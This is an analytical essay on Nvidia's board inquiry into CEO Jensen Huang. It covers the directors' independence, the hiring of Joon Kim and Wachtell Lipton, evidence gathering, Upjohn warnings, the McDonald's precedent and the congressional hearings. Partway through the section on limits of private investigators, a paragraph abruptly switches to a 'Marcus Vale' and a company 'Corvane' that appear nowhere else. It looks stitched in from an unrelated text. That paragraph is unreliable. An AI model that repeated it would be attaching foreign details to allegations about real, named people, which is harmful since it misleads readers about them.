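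Choosing directors is difficult both because of their ties to Huang and because the investigation may reach their own work. According to Nvidia's proxy statement, the governance committee is responsible for trade compliance and for monitoring the anonymous tip process. Neal chaired the committee, and Dabiri, Jones, Lora and Stevens were members. The December notice raised questions in both areas, so any of these five directors who oversaw the investigation would be examining possible failures in systems that their committee supervised.

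The audit committee has a similar problem with the material weaknesses in Nvidia's financial controls. Seawell chaired it, and Coxe, Jones, Lora and Shah were members. Nvidia also had no chief compliance officer to make sure the company followed the rules, so these committees relied on other managers for much of what they knew.

Only Hudson and Nora Johnson, who had not yet joined the board, sat on neither committee in the spring of 2026. Nora Johnson is also the only director who arrived after both the Times article of October 2025 and the Culper Research report. Serving on either committee doesn't mean that a director did something wrong. Lora and Dabiri joined the governance committee only after the June 2025 annual meeting, by which time most of the Megaspeed shipments that the Times traced had taken place.

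### The "captive board" criticism

Jo-Ellen Pozner, an associate professor of management at Santa Clara University, called Nvidia's directors a "captive board" and doubted that they had the heart to question or punish Huang. She said they had become billionaires through Nvidia, and that working with the same chief executive since the company's beginning "makes it impossible for them to act as outsiders". Lin published Pozner's comments on 11 November, the day after the directors hired Kim.

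Mukunda questioned whether directors who had profited so much from Nvidia's success could exercise independence. Nada Kakabadse, a governance professor at Henley Business School, recommends that directors serve no more than eight years (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*). Five of the ten directors have passed that limit: Coxe, Jones, Stevens, Seawell and Hudson.

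Pozner's description fits some directors much better than others. At January's share price, only Stevens, Coxe and Jones held more than $1 billion of Nvidia stock. They are also the only directors who joined in 1993, though Stevens was off the board for two years. Six directors neither joined early nor hold that much stock. Even if the board as a whole is too close to Huang, it could still appoint a committee of directors who are not.

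The other six still serve alongside the early directors, though. A committee reports to colleagues its members see several times a year, and newcomers may defer to people who have watched the company grow from nothing. Jones now leads the board. If he, Coxe and Stevens think Huang is indispensable, a professor or a former restaurant executive would need some confidence to insist that he isn't.

In its proxy statement, Nvidia argues for keeping long-serving directors because they know its business and have overseen it through very different economic conditions. That knowledge is useful in an investigation, since a director who has seen hundreds of large sales is more likely to notice an odd one. Jones and Seawell also understand the chip industry better than a newly appointed former general would.

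Their wealth also makes them hard to intimidate. Nvidia aims to pay each outside director about $340,000 a year, three-quarters of it in stock. Coxe would hardly notice losing that income, so Huang couldn't pressure him by threatening his seat, as he might be able to with a less wealthy director.

Directors who own a lot of stock have a strong reason to find out whether their chief executive is damaging the company, and Nvidia requires all its directors to own some for roughly this reason. But the stock also rises and falls with Huang's reputation. According to Lin, the fall on 9 November reduced Nvidia's value by about $190 billion, or nearly $8 a share. On paper, the fall cost Stevens roughly $270 million, Coxe roughly $240 million and Neal about $1.5 million.

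Directors with large stakes are therefore better suited to some of the committee's questions than others. A big shareholder wants the right answer on whether Nvidia would be better off without Huang, and will lose a great deal if the committee gets it wrong. But the truth about whether restricted chips reached China could cost that shareholder hundreds of millions of dollars, while largely benefiting the government and the public. The December notice put export controls on the list of subjects, which strengthens the case for members with less at stake.

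Events soon tested Pozner's prediction. On 12 November, the day after Lin's article, Nvidia disclosed that Huang had resigned, and Jones later told investors that the board did not intend to bring him back. Wholly captive directors would presumably have tried to keep him. But on 23 November the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him, citing input from senior levels of the U.S. government.

Critics read the reversal as proof of weakness. Kathleen Day, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins Carey Business School, told Huamani and Chan that shareholders "should demand a new board". CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026) quotes another governance expert who saw a "lack of courage". But giving way to the White House is a different problem from being unable to refuse the company's founder. The directors did part with Huang for more than a week,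 so "captive" overstates his hold on them, though it is harder to argue that they can withstand pressure in general.

Every director who could serve on the committee has now voted for Huang to run the company while the investigation is unfinished, and the announcement of the vote also expressed satisfaction with his candour. In *London v. Tyrrell* (2010), Delaware's Court of Chancery said that members of a special litigation committee can lose their independence if they have prejudged the case and investigate in order to confirm their view. The directors can answer that reinstating Huang does not clear him, but it commits them to him more firmly than their statement of confidence on 8 November did.

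### A stronger committee

The board could avoid that difficulty by appointing new directors. It can add seats between annual meetings, as it did for Nora Johnson in May 2026. Two people who had never worked with Huang and had no part in the November decisions could follow the evidence without contradicting themselves. At least one should have experience with investigations or export controls. Someone with a security clearance would be better still, although the government would decide what to share.

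Huang should have no say in choosing these directors. The governance committee would normally recommend the candidates, and three of its five members are Neal, Jones and Stevens. The board could instead ask Nora Johnson and Hudson to lead the search with an outside recruitment firm. This might take several weeks, which is a drawback when investors are waiting for answers, but Kim's team could keep collecting documents in the meantime.

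If the board wants to use only its current members, the most defensible choice is probably Nora Johnson, Hudson and Lora. Nora Johnson had no part in the earlier oversight. Hudson has served for 13 years and chairs the committee that approves Huang's pay, but she sat on neither of the committees whose work is now in question. Lora has been a director only since 2023 and was previously the lead independent director of the homebuilder KB Home. She sits on the audit and governance committees, which is a drawback, and she should step aside from any question about their performance.

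Dabiri would be a reasonable alternative to Lora, but he and Nora Johnson both sit on the export control committee. The two committees would then share two of three members, so the people investigating past failures would also be responsible for the current system. Johnson chairs the export control committee, so even she may need to choose between the two jobs.

This arrangement would leave out Neal and his experience of investigations. That is a loss, but a smaller one because Kim and his firm can supply the expertise. Hiring them wouldn't make the committee independent of the witnesses, however, and Neal may himself be a useful witness about what the board knew.

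Before appointing anyone, the board should have had lawyers ask each candidate about friendships, shared investments, gifts, relatives' jobs and charitable connections with Huang. Directors already answer questionnaires about their ties to the company, but Nasdaq's checklist doesn't cover many of these subjects. If the board did ask about them, it could publish the committee members' names and a short summary of their answers without revealing anything about the evidence. Shareholders would then know whether the members are longtime colleagues of Huang or recent arrivals.

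## Choosing the investigator: Joon H. Kim and Wachtell Lipton

The directors on the investigating committee will probably never read most of the evidence. Kim and his colleagues will choose which emails to open and whom to interview, and the directors will mostly see what the lawyers show them. Even directors who didn't know Huang at all would depend heavily on their law firm.

### How a board picks independent counsel

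The independent directors should run the search themselves. In an ordinary lawsuit, the general counsel, who knows the market and already works with several firms, usually suggests one. If the general counsel does the same when the chief executive is under investigation, one of the chief executive's subordinates helps choose the investigator. The directors can avoid this by drawing up their own list and interviewing two or three firms.

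Each firm then checks for conflicts of interest by searching its records for current and past work for the company, its executives and directors, and anyone else involved, which here would include Megaspeed, Super Micro and Alice Huang. Professional rules limit when lawyers can act against current clients, and generally treat one lawyer's conflict as the whole firm's.

Those rules allow a firm to investigate a company that has paid it for years, but few outsiders would trust the result, and they would trust it even less if the firm had to judge its own earlier advice. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, warned its chairman about its accounting. She advised him not to use Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had worked on some of the deals that worried her. Enron hired the firm anyway and agreed that the lawyers would not second-guess the accounting. In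 October they advised that a wider investigation was unnecessary, and in December Enron filed for bankruptcy.

The directors should also ask about future work, because a firm that hopes to handle the company's next merger has a reason to be lenient. A careful committee asks the firm to take no other work from the company during the investigation and for some years afterwards.

Boards favour former prosecutors partly because they have experience questioning reluctant witnesses and piecing together events from documents, and they know what will interest the Justice Department. Government officials are also more likely to rely on an account from someone who once did their job. But a former prosecutor in private practice usually earns a living by defending companies, and the old title can make an inquiry look more independent than it is.

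Nvidia has published little about its own search. A spokesman said Huang would not take part in choosing counsel, according to the New York Times report that Stanciuc relayed. That was right, but Huang was still chief executive when the directors hired Kim. The company has not disclosed whether anyone who worked for Huang suggested candidates or negotiated terms. Tim Teter, the general counsel and a possible witness, should also have stayed out of the search.

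The directors announced their choice two days after announcing the investigation. They may have started looking soon after the Times story of 29 October. If they started that weekend, they had time for a conflict check but hardly any to compare firms.

### Kim's career

Kim, who is 55, worked at one law firm and one prosecutor's office until this autumn. He joined Cleary Gottlieb, a large New York firm, in 1997 and left in 2000 to become a federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He returned in 2006 and became a partner in 2009, according to his Cleary Gottlieb profile, *Joon H. Kim*. In 2013 he went back to the prosecutor's office as chief counsel to Preet Bharara, the U.S. Attorney. He later ran its criminal division and became Bharara's deputy, according to Wikipedia's *Joon Kim*.

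In March 2017 the Trump administration fired Bharara along with other Obama-appointed prosecutors, and Kim took over as acting U.S. Attorney. He led the office for about ten months, supervising some 220 prosecutors. Geoffrey Berman replaced him in January 2018, the Associated Press (2018) reported, and Kim returned to Cleary Gottlieb that April. Lewallen (2026), in *Wachtell strengthens litigation bench with rare lateral from Cleary*, writes that Kim was acting U.S. Attorney for almost five years, but that is roughly the length of his whole second period in the office.

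Wachtell confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had hired Joon H. Kim, according to Law360's *Wachtell Lipton Taps Ex-US Atty For SDNY From Cleary*. Nvidia's directors retained him 40 days later. The conflict check has to cover both Wachtell and Cleary, because a lawyer who changes firms still owes duties to former clients.

One client listed on Kim's Cleary Gottlieb profile, Sequoia Capital, is the former firm of Nvidia director Mark Stevens. Kim represented Sequoia in lawsuits and investigations that followed the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The link to Nvidia's board is weak because the FTX cases had nothing to do with Nvidia, but the directors should have known about it before they hired him. The profile also describes several clients without naming them, so outsiders cannot check whether those clients have links to the board.

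Much of Kim's experience suits this case. As a prosecutor, he oversaw cases involving sanctions, stolen trade secrets and economic espionage. In one, a Turkish gold trader and a bank executive were charged in a billion-dollar scheme to evade U.S. sanctions on Iran. Experience tracing payments through intermediaries should help him trace chips through resellers. In private practice, he represented Nissan in government investigations of alleged misconduct by its former chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, and helped a bank's board investigate its senior managers.

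The profile does not list a case about export controls on chips. Sanctions law is closely related, but the licensing rules for advanced processors are a separate speciality, and Kim will probably need help with them. On 23 November Nvidia announced that the export control committee was hiring its own lawyers with national security experience. They would provide that help by sharing their expertise with Kim's team. The two groups should keep their conclusions separate, because one is examining past conduct and the other will be advising on the company's current controls.

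### The Cuomo investigation

Kim's best-known investigation concerned Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. In early 2021 several women accused Cuomo of sexual harassment. His office first proposed that Barbara Jones, a former federal judge, review the claims. Critics objected that Jones had worked at the same law firm as one of Cuomo's close advisers. The office then suggested that Letitia James, the state's attorney general, choose an investigator jointly with the state's chief judge, whom Cuomo had nominated. James refused to share the choice, and on 1 March Cuomo's office formally referred the matter to her.

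A week later James appointed Kim and Anne L. Clark, an employment lawyer. The referral let them subpoena documents and testimony. They issued more than 70 subpoenas, collected over 74,000 documents and interviewed 179 people, 41 of them under oath. They questioned Cuomo for about 11 hours.

James published their 165-page report on 3 August 2021. Kim and Clark concluded that Cuomo had sexually harassed 11 women, including current and former state employees, through unwanted touching and suggestive comments, and had broken federal and state law. They also found that his office had retaliated against one of the women after she spoke publicly. For each woman, they set out her account, Cuomo's answer and the evidence supporting either side, so readers could judge the reasoning.

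Cuomo denied touching anyone inappropriately and announced his resignation a week later. He and his lawyers argued that the investigators had left out evidence in his favour. They objected to Kim because he had been a senior figure in the Manhattan prosecutor's office while it investigated Cuomo's administration. They also argued that James had political motives. She began a campaign for governor that October and abandoned it in December.

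The objection to Kim had some merit. His earlier work did not disqualify him, but James could have avoided the objection by choosing an experienced investigator without that history. The findings have held up fairly well. Lawyers for the state assembly reviewed the evidence separately and reached similar conclusions. In January 2024 the U.S. Justice Department, in a settlement with the governor's office, found that Cuomo had subjected at least 13 female state employees to a sexually hostile workplace. Cuomo's lawyer replied that the department had relied on James's report and had not interviewed Cuomo. Several county prosecutors investigated the allegations, and none obtained a conviction. Some called the women credible but said they could not prove a crime.

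At Nvidia, Kim cannot rely on subpoenas or sworn testimony. James, his client in the Cuomo investigation, did not work for Cuomo, had no share in his success and had committed in advance to a public report. Nvidia's directors have worked with Huang for years and have made no such commitment.

A later case of Kim's is closer to Nvidia's. In 2024 he led an investigation of sexual harassment and workplace culture at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, for a special committee of the agency's board. The agency's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, sat on that board, as Huang sits on Nvidia's. More than 500 people contacted the investigators. Kim's team described widespread failures in a 234-page public report. They reported complaints about Gruenberg's temper and doubted whether he could lead the necessary change, though they did not blame him for causing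 the failures. Within two weeks of the report's release, he announced that he would step down once he had a successor.

That is good evidence that Kim will criticise the head of an organisation when its board is paying him. But the committee's two leaders were not Gruenberg's friends or business partners, and Congress was demanding answers.

### Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz

Wachtell has one office, in New York, and far fewer lawyers than most of its main competitors. It is one of the most profitable law firms in the world. AsiaOne's *Wachtell, Nvidia's pick for Huang probe, built reputation in boardroom battles* (2026) calls it "small but elite". Boards hire it mainly for large mergers, lawsuits and fights for control of a company.

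For more than 40 years, Wachtell has been the firm directors call when they come under attack. Its reputation owes most to Martin Lipton, a co-founder, who devised the "poison pill" in 1982. Under this defence, if a hostile bidder buys more than a set share of a company, every other shareholder may buy new stock at a discount. This shrinks the bidder's stake and makes the takeover far more expensive. Directors can use the pill to make a bidder negotiate with them, though critics argue that it also protects poor managers.

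The firm also conducts investigations. The National Basketball Association hired it to examine allegations of racist and sexist conduct by Robert Sarver, the main owner of the Phoenix Suns. Its lawyers interviewed 320 people and reviewed more than 80,000 documents, and the league published their report in September 2022. They found that Sarver had used a racial slur at least five times when repeating other people's words and had treated female employees inappropriately, but they did not find that racial or gender-based hostility had motivated him. Many readers thought that conclusion too generous. The league suspended Sarver for a year and fined him $10 million, and he soon decided to sell the team.

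Six Wachtell litigation partners, led by the firm's co-chair William Savitt, left for Gibson Dunn in July, according to LawFuel's *Shock Move Sees Wachtell Litigation Stars Walk to Rival* (2026). Kim was part of Wachtell's effort to rebuild its litigation practice. His first prominent case there will affect how quickly he establishes himself, which gives him a reason to do it well and perhaps also to please the client.

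No public record has surfaced of Wachtell previously working for Nvidia, Huang or any of the ten independent directors. That is reassuring, but law firms keep most of their client lists private, and several of these directors have served on the boards of other large companies, the kind of client Wachtell represents. The directors could settle the question by publishing a sentence on what the conflict check covered and found.

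### Can a firm that defends boards criticise one?

Wachtell's income depends on directors, who talk to one another and remember which lawyers embarrassed them. If the firm blamed Nvidia's board for missing obvious warnings, the next board in trouble might hire someone else. The firm has also been wary of broad inquiries, and Lipton warned about open-ended investigations in 2010, according to AsiaOne. A narrow inquiry is cheaper and fairer to the person under investigation, but it is less likely to examine the directors' own conduct.

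A board hires an expensive investigator in order to be believed. If prosecutors or senators later found evidence that Kim had missed or played down, the damage to him and to Wachtell would far outweigh the fee. Such failures are unusually likely to be discovered here, because Congress and government agencies are asking about the same events. Kim has also built much of his public reputation on reports that powerful people disliked.

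Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different findings. Wachtell has little to lose by criticising Huang, since its usual clients are boards and a board can survive the loss of a chief executive. Its incentives are worse when it must judge whether the directors ignored the press reports or failed to supervise trade compliance. The reports on Sarver, Cuomo and Gruenberg are weak evidence of how Kim or his new firm would treat the people who hired them, because in each case someone else had asked the lawyers to examine the individual.

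The published mandate does not ask Kim to judge the directors. If the committee later adds that question, it should give the work to a retired judge or to a second firm that does not depend on boards for its business. Kim's team could still hand over the documents and interview notes.

### Who the client is

Nvidia identified Kim's client as "the independent members" of its board on 10 November, but as the investigating committee on 23 November. Both accounts may be true. The independent directors could have signed the first agreement and then handed the lawyers over to the committee. The committee could also consist of all ten independent directors, in which case both descriptions would refer to the same people. Coxe, Jones, Stevens and all of Huang's other long-serving colleagues among them would then be overseeing the investigation.

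The client can tell Kim to stop, widen his search or rewrite a draft. It also normally controls privilege, the legal protection for confidential communications between a client and its lawyers, and so decides whether to show his advice to prosecutors or the public. With all ten directors as the client, Kim might have to interview people who can also give him instructions.

Huang's return to the board makes the point more pressing, because under Delaware law a director can normally see the legal advice that the board receives while he serves on it. The Court of Chancery described the main exceptions in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013). The director can agree in advance to an arrangement that shuts him out. The board can openly form a special committee, which may then keep its own lawyers' advice from other directors. The board can also withhold advice once the director's interests plainly conflict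 with the company's.

If the committee is the client, it can rely on the exception for special committees and has a strong case for keeping Kim's advice from Huang. If the client is the independent directors as a group, they might have to argue that Huang's interests conflict with Nvidia's. That would be awkward because the board's chair said on 23 November that "we have every confidence in Jensen".

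The directors can easily remove the doubt. The engagement letter should name the committee as Kim's only client and bar him from sharing drafts with anyone else, and Huang should agree in writing not to ask for them. Nvidia could then publish those terms without disclosing any evidence.

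## Gathering the evidence

Lawyers in a corporate investigation usually secure the records, read them, and then question people. They question the person under investigation last, because a lawyer who hasn't read the emails can't tell when an answer conflicts with them. Nvidia has not published the steps Kim is taking. Public information about the investigation comes from the company's notice of 4 December, press reports, and the sworn testimony that Huang and Tim Teter, the general counsel, gave to Congress in the first days of December.

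### Securing the records

The work starts with a preservation order, a written instruction to employees to keep anything that might be relevant. Technical staff also turn off the automatic deletion of old emails and chat messages. The order should go to executives and to assistants and security staff, who often have the best record of where an executive was. Employees who ignore it can lose their jobs, and anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation risks up to 20 years in prison.

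Nvidia has not disclosed when it issued such an order for this inquiry. It had a reason to protect its Megaspeed files much earlier, because EconoTimes' *Nvidia Faces Shareholder Suit as Congress Schedules Huang Interview* (2026) reports that federal investigators asked for its sales records on that customer in May 2025.

Huang's messages are a bigger worry. NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports that he told House investigators on 1 December that he routinely deleted them. *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) adds that Huang could not recall whether he had deleted texts with President Trump or Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Deleting messages is common, and normally lawful until a person has a duty to keep them. Neither account establishes when Huang deleted messages or whether they included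 any to Alice Huang. But his phone may hold few messages from 2024 and 2025, the years that matter most.

Next, technicians make forensic images of the company's devices. A forensic image is an exact copy of everything stored on a device, including the remains of deleted files that newer data has not yet overwritten. Software then calculates a short code from the copy. Changing a single character of the copy would produce a different code, so the lawyers can later show that nobody altered the evidence. The technicians also copy mailboxes from the company's servers, which may still hold emails that someone has deleted from a phone.

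Huang's mailbox is an unusually rich source of evidence. Employees across Nvidia emailed him their top five priorities, which he used to check on their work, and some 60 executives reported to him directly, according to Bloomberg's *Whatever. I don't care* (2026). An intruder in that account could have learned what much of the company was working on. Huang's habit of managing by email also helps Kim, because it puts many of the chief executive's instructions in writing.

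### Tracing files, journeys and chips

Access logs record who opened or copied a file and when. Investigators look for unusual activity, such as an engineer downloading hundreds of drawings the night before a trip. This works less well for a chief executive, who has a reason to open almost anything.

Device logs could help establish what happened on one night in Shanghai in 2024. Asked whether Alice Huang ever had unmonitored access to his devices, Jensen Huang replied, "I do not believe so." He later testified that he believed he had once fallen asleep in a room with her and his devices, on that night in Shanghai. Raw Story's *5 explosive admissions from Nvidia lawyer in closed-door hearing transcript* (2026) reports that he admitted she had access to his laptop and phone, but the testimony that NPR quotes supports only the claim that she had an opportunity to use them. If Nvidia managed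 the laptop, its logs may show whether anyone unlocked it that night.

Raw Story also reports that other Nvidia employees don't take personal devices to China, and that Teter told the committees he didn't know what Huang "was thinking about that". Kim can establish what the travel rules were and whether anyone in Nvidia's security department objected.

The lawyers can use calendars, flight records and expense claims to build a dated list of meetings. The list shows only where people were, so they need to compare it with the sales files. If Megaspeed received scarce chips or easier payment terms a few days after a meeting, the lawyers should find out who approved them and why, although the timing could be a coincidence.

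The sales and export files should include orders, serial numbers, checks on the buyer and any emails in which staff argued about whether to ship. They could also settle when Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed. The Justice and Commerce departments have stated that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. Teter testified that he could not recall a June block and had ordered one that October, after Nvidia staff failed to complete a physical check at a Malaysian site. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), an independent writer's account with links to pages of the transcript, describes both versions. The customer database should show who blocked Megaspeed and when, and shipping records would show whether Nvidia sent it any chips between June and October.

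The files may also clarify what Huang knew. According to NPR, he testified that he learned of the block only after the fact and didn't know the reason for it. Teter testified that he told Huang "right away". Both men could be right about the timing if Teter ordered the block and then promptly told Huang. An email or a note of their conversation might show whether Teter also explained the reason.

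### Interviews and the Upjohn warning

Interviews normally begin with assistants, sales staff and compliance officers and work up to senior managers. Two lawyers usually attend, one to ask questions and the other to take notes.

Before interviewing an employee, the lawyer gives an Upjohn warning, named after a 1981 Supreme Court case. Upjohn, a drug company, had asked its managers about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities wanted to see the answers. The Court held that attorney-client privilege could protect such communications. The privilege belongs to the company, but an employee may assume that the lawyer is there to help him. The lawyer therefore explains that she represents the company, not him, and that the company can give his answers to the government without his permission. At Nvidia, the warning should name the investigating committee as the client if Kim represents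 it.

A careless warning can lead to a court dispute years later. When prosecutors charged the finance chief of Broadcom, another chip company, he tried to keep his statements to the company's outside lawyers out of court. The lawyers said they had warned him, but he didn't remember it and they had no written record. The trial judge sided with him, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2009 because he had known that the lawyers would pass his account to the company's auditors. The trial judge later dismissed the charges.

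Employees aren't under oath in these interviews, but lying can still be a crime if they expect the lawyers to repeat their answers to federal investigators. In 2004, former executives of the software company Computer Associates pleaded guilty to obstructing justice after misleading the company's outside lawyers in this way.

Nvidia has not disclosed whom Kim has interviewed. Teter is an important witness. Bloomberg reports that he went to Huang's house after the Financial Times described the relationship as romantic on 6 November, and that Huang then confessed to him. Kim needs any notes Teter made. He should also ask whether Teter warned Huang that he was acting for Nvidia, since Huang might have thought he was confiding in his own lawyer.

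According to Bloomberg, Huang had denied the affair since late 2025, when someone questioned him internally. Kim should find out who asked, what Huang answered and whether any director heard about it. He can also look for records of a possible favour. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* that Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, said Teter had testified that Alice Huang asked Huang for a government relations job at Nvidia. The request alone doesn't show that Nvidia offered her a job, but personnel files should show whether the company acted on it.

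Teter works for Huang again and may have to give evidence against him. Most of the other witnesses inside Nvidia are in the same position. The committee should promise in writing to protect them, and no witness should be dismissed or have their pay cut during the inquiry without the committee's approval.

In the final interview, the lawyers show the subject the documents and ask him to explain them. This tests their case and gives him a fair chance to answer it. If his House interview is a guide, Huang will often say he doesn't remember. The committees counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in nearly 12 hours. Those counts are hard to interpret without the questions, and few people can remember every meeting from two years ago. But showing a witness his own email makes it harder for him to claim he doesn't remember.

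### What private lawyers cannot reach

Without subpoenas, Kim can't make hotels or banks hand over records, or make Megaspeed or Alice Huang answer his questions. Federal law also generally bars phone and messaging companies from giving a private law firm the contents of a customer's messages without consent.

Nvidia can search the devices it owns, but it needs Huang's permission to search his personal phone. He has promised to cooperate fully, so the committee should ask for his permission and record his answer. If he refused, the directors could make consent a condition of his job, though they could not seize the phone.

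Several likely witnesses live in Asia, where Kim cannot compel anyone to talk, and Chinese law restricts sending some data abroad. Foreign police may not supply the missing evidence. Singapore's police are investigating Megaspeed, but the country's home affairs ministry said its authorities had not investigated Alice Huang's alleged ties to Jensen Huang or to Chinese intelligence, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Names Investigators as Lawmakers Question Huang's Contacts* (2026).

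Kim's lack of access to classified intelligence also limits what he can learn about Huang's security clearance. Huang acknowledged to the House committees that he held an active clearance during the relationship and never reported it, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang gives new details of Alice Huang affair* (2026). ABC News reports that the Energy Department issued the clearance and revoked it after he resigned.

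Marcus Vale told senators that lawyers had advised him he didn't need to disclose the affair. If they were Corvane's lawyers, the company knew more than it has admitted, and the board's investigator can read the advice. If they were his personal lawyers, Vale can keep it private. Either way, the value of the advice depends on what he told them.

The investigation is therefore much better at finding some kinds of leak than others.

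| How a secret might have left | What Kim can examine | What it means if he finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Email or upload from an Nvidia account | Server records and access logs | A leak by this route is unlikely, if the logs go back far enough |
| Someone used an unattended company laptop | Records of logins, opened files and attached drives | A leak is less likely, but a skilled intruder may leave few traces |
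| Someone used an unattended personal phone | The phone, if Huang agrees | Little, especially if he has replaced it or deleted data |
| Huang mentioned plans in conversation | The memories of those present | Almost nothing |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a director starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that secrets leaked, and that the lawyers would detect half of all leaks. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 11 per cent. If they would detect only one leak in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 18 per cent, so the director has learned hardly anything.

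A chief executive carries the most valuable information in his head, including future products, prices and which customers will get scarce chips. An incriminating email could prove that a secret left Nvidia, but the lack of one would not prove that Huang never discussed a secret over dinner. Huang testified that it never crossed his mind that Alice Huang might be a spy. Even if that is entirely true, he could still have told her something useful.

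### How McDonald's missed evidence on its own servers

Because Kim has no power over outsiders, it is more important that he search everything Nvidia controls. An incomplete search was costly for McDonald's. In October 2019 its board heard that Steve Easterbrook, the chief executive, was having a relationship with an employee, which company policy prohibited. Outside lawyers questioned them both and reviewed his phone. He told the lawyers that the relationship had not been physical and that there had been no others. Within weeks the directors dismissed him "without cause," which let him keep stock awards worth tens of millions of dollars.

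In July 2020, an employee reported another relationship involving Steve Easterbrook, the former chief executive of McDonald's, and investigators searched the company's email servers. According to the lawsuit McDonald's filed that August, they found photographs attached to emails from his work account, which showed that he had been involved with three more employees. The lawsuit also said he had approved a stock grant worth hundreds of thousands of dollars for one of them. McDonald's alleged that he had deleted the emails from his phone before lawyers looked at it in 2019, but copies remained on the company's servers.

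Easterbrook argued that McDonald's could not claim he had deceived it when the evidence was on its own computers. A Delaware judge allowed the case to go ahead in 2021. That December, Easterbrook apologised and returned cash and shares that the company valued at more than $105 million.

In January 2023, the SEC announced its finding that Easterbrook had misled investors about the reasons for his departure by concealing the other relationships. Without admitting or denying this, he agreed to a $400,000 penalty and a five-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. The SEC also faulted McDonald's for not telling shareholders that its directors had used their discretion to treat the dismissal as without cause. It did not fine the company, partly because McDonald's had cooperated and recovered his severance.

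McDonald's first inquiry was fast because it concentrated on one relationship and largely accepted the chief executive's word about the rest. An email search would have cost very little compared with $105 million, which McDonald's might never have recovered without the second tip. Nvidia's inquiry is broader because the December notice includes relationships with employees. But Huang's habit of deleting messages creates the same risk of missing evidence, so Kim should compare his phone with Nvidia's servers and with the phones of the people he wrote to.

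Nvidia's problem is also harder in one way, because the best evidence about Alice Huang may be in Beijing or in an American intelligence agency, whereas McDonald's already had the evidence it needed.

### The government inquiries

Federal agencies have been investigating the chip sales longer than the board has. The Justice and Commerce departments have publicly confirmed an investigation of Megaspeed over possible export-control violations. Commerce began examining the company in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

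It is less clear whether the FBI is investigating Huang. Trump said on 9 November that the bureau was looking into a matter involving Huang, but did not describe it. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department appears to have confirmed an inquiry. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), a Justice Department official told Newsweek on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

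How reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly the government investigated. Bloomberg reported that after Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, Kessler's staff faced limits on investigating Megaspeed and had to send their requests to Nvidia through him. Yildirim relays that report, along with the claim that the Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its case. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a similar New York Times report. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Prosecutors sometimes ask another agency to pause its work to keep the two investigations from interfering with each other, so the pause alone doesn't show that anyone protected Nvidia.

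Congress responded quickly once the story broke. The three Republican House committee chairs proposed a closed-door briefing for 18 November and wanted Huang's answer by the 11th. Lin notes that Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, issued a joint statement on 9 November demanding answers from Nvidia and tighter limits on chip exports to China. Three days later, the senior Democrats on two more committees opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with the company, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

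Huang resigned the day after the House deadline. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on China eventually questioned him under oath on 1 December and Teter on 2 December. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Huang. CBS News' *House lawmakers release transcript of Nvidia general counsel Tim Teter interview* reports that the committees have since published both transcripts, the second on 7 December. Huang is due before the House intelligence committee on 10 December.

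The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public for nearly four hours on 3 December. He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He said Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent press reports. This suggests that its earlier checks on the customer had been incomplete.

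Huang revealed little about the board's inquiry. He confirmed that he had not volunteered information about his affairs to the board, and he told Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, that the directors had not directly questioned him about them until recently. This is consistent with Bloomberg's report of earlier denials if an executive, rather than a director, had asked him. If the directors did wait until recently, more than a year may have passed between the first press account of his meetings with Alice Huang and their first direct question. Ricketts said he didn't believe Huang and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members.

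Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling. "Not that I recall," he answered, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. He also said that, to his knowledge, no law enforcement body had asked him to preserve or hand over records. Kim can check whether the May 2025 request for Nvidia's sales records reached Huang, since it may have gone only to the legal department.

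### Working alongside Congress and prosecutors

The congressional transcripts give Kim long sworn accounts from his two most important witnesses, which he could not have obtained himself. He can compare them line by line with Nvidia's emails. Government investigators may also share some of what they obtain from banks, phone companies and foreign police.

But witnesses can read the transcripts too. Huang can study Teter's 183-page transcript before his final interview and prepare an answer to each conflict. Employees who fear a criminal case may hire their own lawyers and decline to talk, even if they lose their jobs for it. Prosecutors may also ask Kim to postpone an interview so they can question the witness first, which could delay the inquiry by months.

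Kim has to cooperate with prosecutors without letting them run his investigation. In 2019 a federal judge in Manhattan criticised the government for effectively outsourcing its inquiry into interest-rate rigging at Deutsche Bank to the bank's own lawyers. She found that one trader's statements in interviews were compelled, because he would have lost his job if he had refused to be interviewed. Prosecutors can't freely use such statements against the person who made them. The committee should therefore decide for itself whom Kim interviews and what he asks, and keep a record of those decisions.

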